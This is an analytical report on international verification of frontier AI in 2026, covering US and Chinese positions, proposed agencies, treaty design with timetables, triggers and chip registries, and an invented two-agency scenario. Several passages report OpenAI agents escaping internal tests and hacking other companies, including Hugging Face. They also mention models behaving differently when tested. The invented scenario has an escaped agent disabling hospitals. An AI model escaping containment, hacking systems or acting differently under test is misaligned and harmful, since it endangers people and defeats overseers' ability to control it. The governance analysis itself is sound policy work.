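### Have they ruled out a strong start?

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump said that the United States totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said the Justice Department would keep watch instead. That month he called worries about AI safety a "hoax", according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026).

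Yet within days he had made an agreement with China about AI risks. He seems to object to global institutions and to anything that would slow American companies, but not to every deal with a rival. It would still be hard to persuade him to accept inspection, because a government that thinks it is winning has little reason to let inspectors see how. The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026) reports that before the meeting he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is". ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes him telling the UN that the United States was leading China "by a lot".

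American domestic policy is another obstacle. In June Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them, as described in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Belfield expects governments to want international monitoring so that foreign companies can't undercut strict domestic rules. That incentive is weak in the United States, where the federal system is voluntary.

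China is friendlier to international bodies, but it is not clear that it would accept inspectors. Its foreign ministry said in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. China presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and share the technology with poorer countries, which resembles the early IAEA's role in promoting nuclear technology. In earlier UN talks on digital policy, China promoted strict sovereignty and non-interference, according to Chatham House. Those principles would be hard to reconcile with short-notice inspections of Chinese data centres.

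Chinese warnings about AI became much more dramatic in November 2026. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, wrote that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs cautions that some may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the article doesn't call for slowing AI development.

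Vadim Kozyulin, a scholar at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, says in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that an IAEA for AI is unlikely because verification is practically impossible, citing the secrecy of advanced projects and the huge number of users. This is too pessimistic about large data centres, where inspectors could already count chips if governments let them in. But a government that didn't want inspectors would still find the argument convenient.

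The United States has ruled out a global agency with power over AI, at least under Trump. It is less certain that the United States and China would refuse mutual inspections, because neither appears to have formally proposed them to the other. In 1946, by contrast, the Soviet Union turned down an actual plan. An offer today would probably fail, but that is a guess based on the two governments' interests.

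The same evidence is also a problem for supporters of a modest agency. Trump rejected *any* global scheme, and his government voted against the membership of a panel that only writes reports. The dialogue and alert channel that the United States and China have both accepted are less than a modest agency, because neither has a charter that members could later expand. A modest agency may be possible only if other governments are willing to start it without the United States.

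Positions moved quickly during 2026, however. In May the two leaders agreed only to have a conversation, and by November Trump was talking about joint guardrails and saying of superintelligence that "it may be too super". All of this movement was towards talks rather than verification. Talks can come first, though. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their nuclear hotline in June 1963, the same month that the Soviet Union dropped its opposition to IAEA safeguards.

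### Who asked for outside checks

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has gone further than other diplomats. In November he asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He told the Security Council that AI should have credible, independent oversight and that countries needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. Those methods might not check whether countries keep their promises. Governments could agree on how to test whether a model helps people to make weapons and still not let anyone visit a data centre. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

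Britain wants a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, beneficial uses and independent checks. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could remove the independent checks from the text.

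Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed France's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". That phrase leaves a lot of room to refuse a test. The signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

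Company leaders asked for stronger measures as the year went on. In May OpenAI supported a US-led body that would include China. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) says the body would set safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy, but doesn't mention inspections. In June Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. By September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted an industry-wide slowdown, third-party audits and international guardrails.

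Amodei and Altman spoke to the Security Council on 23 September, at its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman asked for common standards on testing, risk assessment and human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He left open who would do the verifying and whether they could enter a data centre.

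| Proposal or agreement | Backed by | Status in early December 2026 | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Agreed in September | None |
| Paris Call | Six countries, ten companies | Signed in November | Testing "where appropriate" |
| World AI cooperation organisation | China | Proposed in July 2025 | None in the original proposal |
| US-led body including China | OpenAI | Proposed in May | None mentioned |
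| Common standards | Altman | Proposed in September | Countries verify compliance, by unspecified means |
| Third-party audits | Amodei | Proposed in September | Audits of companies |
| Risk management framework | Guterres | Requested within a year | Independent oversight |
| Manchester Compact | Britain | Planned for 2027 | Independent checks |

In the table, proposals mention outside checks more often than agreements do, and the only agreement between the two leading AI powers mentions none.

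The companies' sincerity is open to question. ABC News notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in the week after their leaders first called for the industry to "pace the frontier". A company may sincerely want rules that bind everyone but refuse to slow down alone, or it may ask for rules it doesn't expect to get. Employees have also applied some pressure. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a statement in which about 1,337 people, including senior staff at the major Western labs, asked the US government to help pace AI progress.

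### Verification without the United States or China

If other governments went ahead alone, as Chesterman and Hall suggest, most of what they would want to check would be outside their control. Camelli and de Mooij cite an estimate that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

But some of those data centres are in other countries, whose governments can pass laws that let inspectors in. Members of a coalition could inspect American-run sites in Europe, Asia or the Gulf and share what they found. Companies could respond by moving their most sensitive work back to the United States, and the coalition would then learn mainly about less important training runs.

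Counting chips looks more promising, because the key factories are mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, and inspectors there could record new chips before they went to America or China. This would limit how many chips the buyers could hide, though it would not show how they used them. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and could hardly run such a system against its wishes.

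The coalition could also use access to its markets as leverage. The European Union already has binding testing requirements for some models, and companies want to sell there. American aviation officials used access to their market in a similar way when they began assessing foreign regulators. However, a rule about sales covers only models that a company wants to sell. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test in July 2026, so a European inspector would have had no product to inspect.

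President Macron made a more ambitious proposal at the UN, that countries pool their money and computing power to build a frontier open-source model that depends on neither great power, according to 정 (2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*. A shared data centre would be a good place to try out power meters and chip registers, because its owners could give inspectors full access without asking anyone else. But nobody can recall an open model after its release, so the project could also create the kind of problem inspectors are supposed to prevent.

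A coalition of this kind could verify some useful facts, especially about chips, and prepare verification methods, but it could not determine whether the most advanced American and Chinese projects were safe.

### Would a serious incident change minds?

Several incidents in 2026 partly test what governments would accept. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), AI agents inside OpenAI began breaking loose in May, were active across the internet in June and were hacking other companies by July. The three are prominent campaigners against superintelligence and their summary is dramatic, but OpenAI has acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in.

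At the end of July, the company started to explain publicly what had happened. Within two months, Altman and Amodei were calling for restraint, the Security Council had met, and Washington had proposed its alert system to Beijing. The incidents probably contributed to all of this. They can't explain the US-China dialogue itself, which Trump and Xi agreed to in May, before the public knew about the incidents. Trump still rejected outside oversight, in the same week that the company leaders asked for it.

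These incidents did fairly little physical or financial damage, so a disaster might have a much larger effect on what governments would accept. Governments gave the IAEA broader tools only after the discoveries in Iraq, and American officials started assessing foreign aviation regulators after a crash. But in both cases, supporters of more checks could point to a specific failure that checks might have prevented. The cause of an AI disaster might be disputed for months, particularly if the company or government responsible controlled the evidence.

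Governments' willingness to accept inspection would also depend on where the harm occurred. If an American model shut down Chinese hospitals, China would have a strong reason to demand access to the developer's records, and the United States would need some way to show that it hadn't ordered an attack. Inspection could then suit both governments. If the same model did its damage inside an American military laboratory, the US government would probably first classify everything and take closer control of the project, and it would be less willing than before to admit foreign inspectors.

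## Designs that start small but commit to growth

An agency's founding text sets both its initial powers and the rules for changing them. Two AI agencies could each open with forty staff and no inspections, yet differ greatly if one needs every member's consent before it can visit a data centre and the other's charter gives a date for the first visit.

Governments can start with a small agency and still commit to a stronger one by settling in its charter how it will grow. Each step then happens unless enough members agree to stop it, whereas in most weak bodies nothing happens until the members agree to act.

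### Dates in the charter

The simplest commitment is to write inspection powers into the charter but delay their use, so that the agency doesn't have to win an amendment later. Article XII of the IAEA's Statute did this. According to the IAEA's edition of the Statute, its three amendments, which took effect in 1963, 1973 and 1989, changed only Article VI, on the Board of Governors.

But Article XII had no timetable, so members could leave parts of it unused for decades without breaking any rule. An AI charter could set a start date for each power. Chip counts might begin a year after the treaty took effect and routine visits after two years, unless two-thirds of members voted to postpone them.

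A date also needs a consequence for missing it. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty late had eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea, which joined in December 1985, took until April 1992. Setting a date also means guessing when the technology will be ready. If a charter schedules secure monitoring devices for year five and they aren't ready, the agency has to postpone the step or install devices that a capable state can fool. It would be safer to set dates for methods that need little new technology, such as counting chips, and make the others depend on whether outside experts can break the equipment.

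### Protocols and majority votes

A framework treaty contains general duties and a procedure for adding protocols, which are separate agreements with specific rules. This structure keeps disputes over details from delaying the whole treaty. The ozone agreements worked this way, with a framework in 1985 and binding limits two years later.

The obvious danger is that the protocols are never agreed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites advice from Maas and José Villalobos that an AI framework should list its protocols at the outset, with a timetable for negotiating each one. It also cites a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others that names nine possible protocols. A list with a timetable is better than a vague promise, but states can meet a deadline for negotiating without reaching agreement. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated for six years without agreeing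 on a protocol.

AI already has one framework treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. Eighteen countries and the European Union had signed it by March 2026, but it was still not legally binding, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of its twenty jurisdictions had negotiated or signed the convention, but that doing so had not given any of them a duty aimed at general-purpose models. The convention's drafters were not trying to control frontier AI, and the text provides almost no basis for inspections.

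The Montreal Protocol's procedure for changing its limits may be more useful to copy. Members can tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers without ratifying the change. They try for consensus first. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limit binds every member about six months later, even those that voted against it. Members have generally agreed without a vote, perhaps because each knows that holding out alone would achieve little.

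An AI agency could use the same rule to lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve, or to increase the number of visits to a site. The adjustment rule can't create a new kind of duty, though. To add a new family of chemicals, the HFCs, in 2016, governments needed an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A majority could therefore extend inspection only if the AI charter included it from the start. Large powers would also want more than one vote in twenty. If the required majority had to represent half the world's AI computing, the United States could probably block any change alone.

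*Beyond the Threshold*, a forum post from 2026, suggests avoiding votes by tying the threshold to the most capable model publicly known, so that it moves automatically. But the threshold could rise when it should fall. Suppose the largest training run uses 10<sup>27</sup> calculations and the agency checks every run above a hundredth of that, or 10<sup>25</sup>. If the largest run grows to 10<sup>29</sup>, the threshold rises to 10<sup>27</sup>, and the agency stops checking new runs at 10<sup>26</sup>, even though better algorithms have made runs of that size more dangerous. Such a rule keeps the agency's workload manageable but can let runs above a fixed level of danger go unchecked.

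### Powers that wait for a trigger

Some governments might accept inspectors only once AI is clearly dangerous. An agency's charter can therefore specify in advance what evidence of danger would trigger inspections. For instance, inspectors might gain access to a developer's records if tests showed that its model gave a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, or if an AI system caused serious harm abroad.

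These designs are attractive because governments settle the terms while they are calm. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If governments had already agreed on a trigger for expanding the agency's powers, it could act during the crisis instead of waiting for negotiations.

It is hard to decide when the condition for growth has been met. Compute is easy to count but only a rough guide to danger, so *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, 2024) proposes using a compute threshold only as a filter that prompts a closer look. Tests of what a model can do are more relevant, but a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. A trigger based on incidents gives countries a reason not to report accidents, because reporting one would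 bring in inspectors. The trigger should therefore depend mainly on harm that other countries can see for themselves.

Someone can also remove a trigger before it is used. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate before a model crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with goals it calls non-binding, as Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* reports. Anthropic could withdraw the commitment without anyone else's consent because it had made it alone, whereas a treaty can at least require other members to agree to such a change.

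### The Uppsala model

Three researchers at a workshop run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre combined triggers with continuous monitoring. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, published in June 2026, propose an "AI Treaty Organization" with three layers:

- a Global AI Monitoring Network that would collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, along with data that companies volunteered
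- on-site inspections, either as routine visits to the most important facilities or in response to an anomaly or a member's request
- automatic triggers for a challenge inspection when computing patterns look suspicious, so that no government has to make an accusation.

The last layer responds to a problem with the chemical weapons treaty, whose challenge inspections have gone unused. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't make formal challenges when a great power protects the suspected cheat. Intimidation can't stop a monitoring network from raising an alarm.

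The layers rank the checks by how routinely the organisation would use them, not by when each would begin. On its first day the organisation would presumably have the legal right to all three, but little data from the network and no settled procedure for visits. It would therefore start with strong legal powers, and its practical powers would grow as engineers built the system. Members would also have a few years to get used to remote monitoring before many inspectors arrived.

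Much depends on how sensitive the organisation makes the alarm. If it is too sensitive, compliant data centres will face constant investigations, and members will start to ignore the results or vote to switch it off. If it isn't sensitive enough, a careful cheat will avoid triggering it. Every government that expects to trigger the alarm will put pressure on whoever sets the level. Staffing could be just as hard. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The proposal also does not address whether the United States and China would ever sign such a treaty.

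### Martin and Kelly's model

Legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Just Security, 2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that it is possible to constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

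Restraint makes sense for each side only if it has enough confidence that the other is also holding back. This is why Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, wants a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that works without trust. An agency relying on audited constraints would therefore need auditing rights from the day the constraints took effect. It could phase in the constraints, starting with a few companies or a few rules, but auditing for each rule would have to start when the rule did. Otherwise, each government would be limiting its own companies with only its rival's word that the other side was doing the same.

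### Starting with the willing

A small group can also inspect its own members first and admit others only if they accept the same terms, so the least willing government doesn't set the terms for everyone. Growth would change who does the inspecting. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two countries, the countries inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used an international organisation's inspectors about 47 per cent of the time, roughly ten times the rate in two-country agreements. The number of pairs helps to explain the difference, since two members make one pair but twenty make 190, too many for mutual inspections to be organised. A group that hopes to grow should probably hire neutral inspectors early, before its founders become attached to sending their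 own.

Which countries found the agency matters more than how many do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal by a scholar named Robinson for immediate talks between the United States and China, leading to an initial agency by 2028. Those two countries would account for most of what needs checking. But if the founders keep a veto, as they would in MIRI's draft, any of them could block a decision, as in any consensus body, though fewer members would have that power. A coalition of middle powers could give up the veto more easily but would have much less to inspect.

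### Inspection in return for chips

None of these designs gives a reluctant state much reason to join. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, said in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* that most states are in the IAEA "for the carrots", such as help with radiotherapy and power plants. Robichaud doubted that there is an equivalent for AI, because companies already sell it to almost anyone.

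Belfield's answer is advanced chips, which most countries can't make and all of them want. His Secure Chips Agreement would do for his International AI Agency what the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for the IAEA. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant with its standards. The agreement has four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records every sale and transfer. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
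2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so that if a chip goes missing, the last registered holder is responsible. Auditors check a random sample of chips at factories, sellers and data centres.
3. New chips must have security features. Some would confirm a chip's location, and some would limit how fast it can exchange data with others. A chip might also need regular digital permission to keep working at full speed.
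4. Members withhold chips from states outside the agency.

Exporting countries could carry out the early phases to stop smuggling, before anyone agreed to create an agency. The threat in the last phase would also remain effective. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile enough of them to ignore the agreement for long.

Belfield acknowledges the plan's drawbacks. Withholding chips encourages smuggling, more efficient algorithms and new chip industries outside the agreement. It also divides the world into countries that are allowed a powerful technology and countries that are not, which is an old complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the plan. China might see it as hostile, although Belfield replies that it would at least offer a way out of the current export controls.

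A bigger problem is that the Secure Chips Agreement gives chipmaking countries leverage over their customers but not over the United States, the ally they rely on for defence. The agreement could bring dozens of importing countries under inspection and still leave out the frontier AI companies, unless the United States decided that access to other countries' data centres was worth opening its own.

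### Research as the agency's first duty

Under a less demanding plan, the agency would begin by building its own tools. *An IAEA for AI* (2026), an open letter to two Anthropic staff members, argues that engineers can develop a verification method fairly quickly, but that building an institution rival states trust may take a decade. The letter proposes starting both at once by founding an agency that is legally required to commission the method it will later use.

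The companies would fund the agency. Anthropic would contribute about $1 billion, held in escrow until an agreed number of other contributors joined. This matching rule is meant to keep a single donor from owning the agency and the first donor from paying alone. Companies would have to pay to be recognized as legitimate frontier developers.

Under this plan, the agency could do useful work before it had any inspections to carry out. It could develop effective verification methods, which Scher and Thiergart think could help bring about agreements as well as enforce them. It could also build the mutually trusted data centre that one scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* requires.

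But a research duty commits the agency only to study, not to inspect. The agency might produce an excellent device in 2031 and then need every member's consent to install it. The charter would need to specify what happens when a method passes its tests. Even then, as the letter admits, the problem of getting the great powers' consent remains unsolved. Taking contributions from many companies would not remove their influence either, since an agency with ten donors from the industry it checks still depends on that industry.

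### Review dates, expiry dates and exits

Founders can require members to review the charter after a few years. Such a requirement is easy to agree to but doesn't achieve much by itself. The IAEA's Statute put a general review on the agenda of the fifth annual conference, but no change to the safeguards article followed.

An expiry date puts more pressure on members to act, because they lose the agreement if they do nothing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces and the environment, and found that none specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end. For limits on AI development, a fixed period followed by a vote would be clear and easy to verify. But developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the last years preparing to race, and interested parties would know when to lobby.

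Finke therefore recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. The same idea could apply to an agency's powers. Its charter might expire after five years unless members approved an inspection system by then. This would prevent the agency from surviving for decades as a forum for discussion only. But it would also let opponents of inspection end the agency by waiting for the deadline, so the clause works only if those opponents would be sorry to lose the agency.

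A treaty also needs a rule for leaving. Finke suggests four months' notice, based on how quickly a company has built a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead. Four months may be too short for inspections, however, because a government that learned in January of an inspection in June could leave the treaty by May.

### Two invented agencies

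In this invented example, governments set up two AI agencies in January 2028, each with forty staff and the same twenty member countries. Two of the members, the fictional rivals Norland and Sudland, are home to nearly all frontier developers. Both agencies test models and publish guidance. A member can leave either agency by giving twelve months' notice, but it must meet its obligations until the notice period ends.

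The Consensus Agency can gain a new power only if all twenty members agree. The Timetable Agency's charter contains these steps:

- From January 2028, members declare every data centre above 10 megawatts.
- From January 2029, inspectors can visit declared sites and count the chips.
- From January 2031, they can install monitoring devices that outside experts have tried and failed to break.
- If an AI system seriously harms people in another member country, inspectors can examine the developer's records and data centres within thirty days. A panel of five scientists decides by majority whether an incident qualifies.

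Fourteen members can vote to postpone a step or suspend the incident rule. Members chose the panel by majority vote in 2028 for a five-year term.

In March 2029 an AI agent gets out of an internal test at a company in Norland. It disables hospital computers in four countries, including Sudland, for five days, and some patients die. Norland's government blames criminals who had stolen the model and says it will investigate.

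At the Consensus Agency's emergency meeting in April, eighteen members ask for a one-off inspection of the company, but Norland's objection blocks it. When someone then proposes a permanent power to inspect after incidents, Sudland objects as well, because the rule would apply to its own laboratories. By December the agency has published a voluntary form for reporting accidents, but none of its staff has been inside a data centre.

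The Timetable Agency's inspectors have been counting chips since January, so they already know the company's declared sites. In April the panel decides by four votes to one that the incident qualifies. Norland needs fourteen members to suspend the rule but finds only five, so it has to admit inspectors by mid-May. It opens the company's records but keeps one building closed, saying the work there is military. The inspectors establish when the agent got out and when the company noticed, but they can't tell whether another copy is running in the closed building.

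| Decision | Who can block it in the Consensus Agency | Who can block it in the Timetable Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Starting chip counts in January 2029 | Any member | Fourteen members together |
| Ruling that the incident is serious enough | Any member | Three of the five scientists |
| Entering the company's data centre | Any member, including Norland | Fourteen members together; Norland can also refuse, but breaks the treaty |
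| Adding a power that the charter leaves out | Any member | Any member can refuse to ratify it, but only for itself |
| Norland's departure | Nobody | Nobody |

Norland can keep inspectors out of a building under either charter. Under the Consensus Agency's charter it can do so lawfully, but under the Timetable Agency's it has to break a promise publicly while people are still angry about the hospitals. How much that difference matters depends on how the other members respond. Norland might well open the last building if a breach also meant losing its supply of advanced chips, but it might not if the only penalty were embarrassment.

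### Would anyone sign?

The example assumes that Norland and Sudland joined both agencies, but getting governments to join is the hardest part. If a government refuses inspectors today and expects to dislike them just as much in 2029, it will also refuse to promise to admit them then, or it will sign and leave before the date arrives.

Delaying inspections helps only if something about the bargain changes in the meantime. The technology may improve so that inspections reveal fewer secrets. What each government knows may also change. In 2028 neither Norland nor Sudland can tell whose model will cause the first disaster, so each might give up its right to refuse inspections in exchange for the right to inspect the other. After March 2029 one of them knows that it is the accused and has no reason to make the trade. More cynically, the ministers who sign may expect to be out of office before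 the inspectors come.

Large powers have accepted automatic rules before. Under the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. From 1995, the WTO adopted rulings unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. The United States accepted this, but appointments to the appeals body still needed consensus, and Washington blocked them until, in December 2019, too few judges were left to hear a case. The automatic system had worked for more than twenty years, which is a long time by the standards of AI. But an agency's founders would need to check every appointment and budget rule for a hidden veto, as the Timetable Agency's founders did with their panel.

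Trade is also less sensitive than security. Robert Trager, a political scientist quoted by CyberScoop in 2023, knew of no case in which major powers had agreed to limit a technology that they considered very important for their security and that had no military substitute. Inspection alone doesn't limit a technology, but governments will suspect that limits will follow.

Rivals will also ask whether the timetable locks in the current ranking. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. The naval treaty of 1922 supports the first claim. It allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was withdrawing, and was free of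 the limits two years later. Equal inspection rights would be easier to defend than unequal limits, though the leading country has more secrets for inspectors to see.

Making it harder to leave would not solve the problem. Finke points out that governments prefer agreements they can plausibly leave, especially when their view of AI may change quickly, and that a government with no lawful way out is more likely to cheat. A long notice period is probably the best compromise. A member can still leave, but the others have time to respond. A member that gives notice also warns the others publicly, whereas a state can quietly block a consensus body without giving any such warning.

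A rough calculation shows how much reluctance a timetable can afford:

*chance of inspection in time = chance that the key states join × chance that inspection then works when needed*

Suppose the key states have an 80 per cent chance of joining a consensus agency, which then has a 5 per cent chance of gaining inspection powers in time. The overall chance of inspection is 4 per cent. If an agency with a timetable has only a 30 per cent chance of attracting those states, but a 50 per cent chance of making inspection work once they join, the overall chance is 15 per cent. The timetable gives the better chance of inspection unless it pushes the chance of joining below 8 per cent. These numbers are invented, and they count only inspection, although a consensus agency might do useful testing in the meantime. But they show why a charter that fewer states would sign can still be worth proposing.

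In late 2026, the chance that Washington would sign a promise of inspections by a set date may be below 8 per cent. Preparation is more realistic. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. Neither step commits any country to admit inspectors. The notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier MIRI text, accept that states may prefer smaller first steps, as long as these keep stronger options open. Negotiators could test whether the first steps keep those options open by proposing a timetable anyway. A government that will join only if the dates are removed from the charter would probably vote against inspections later.
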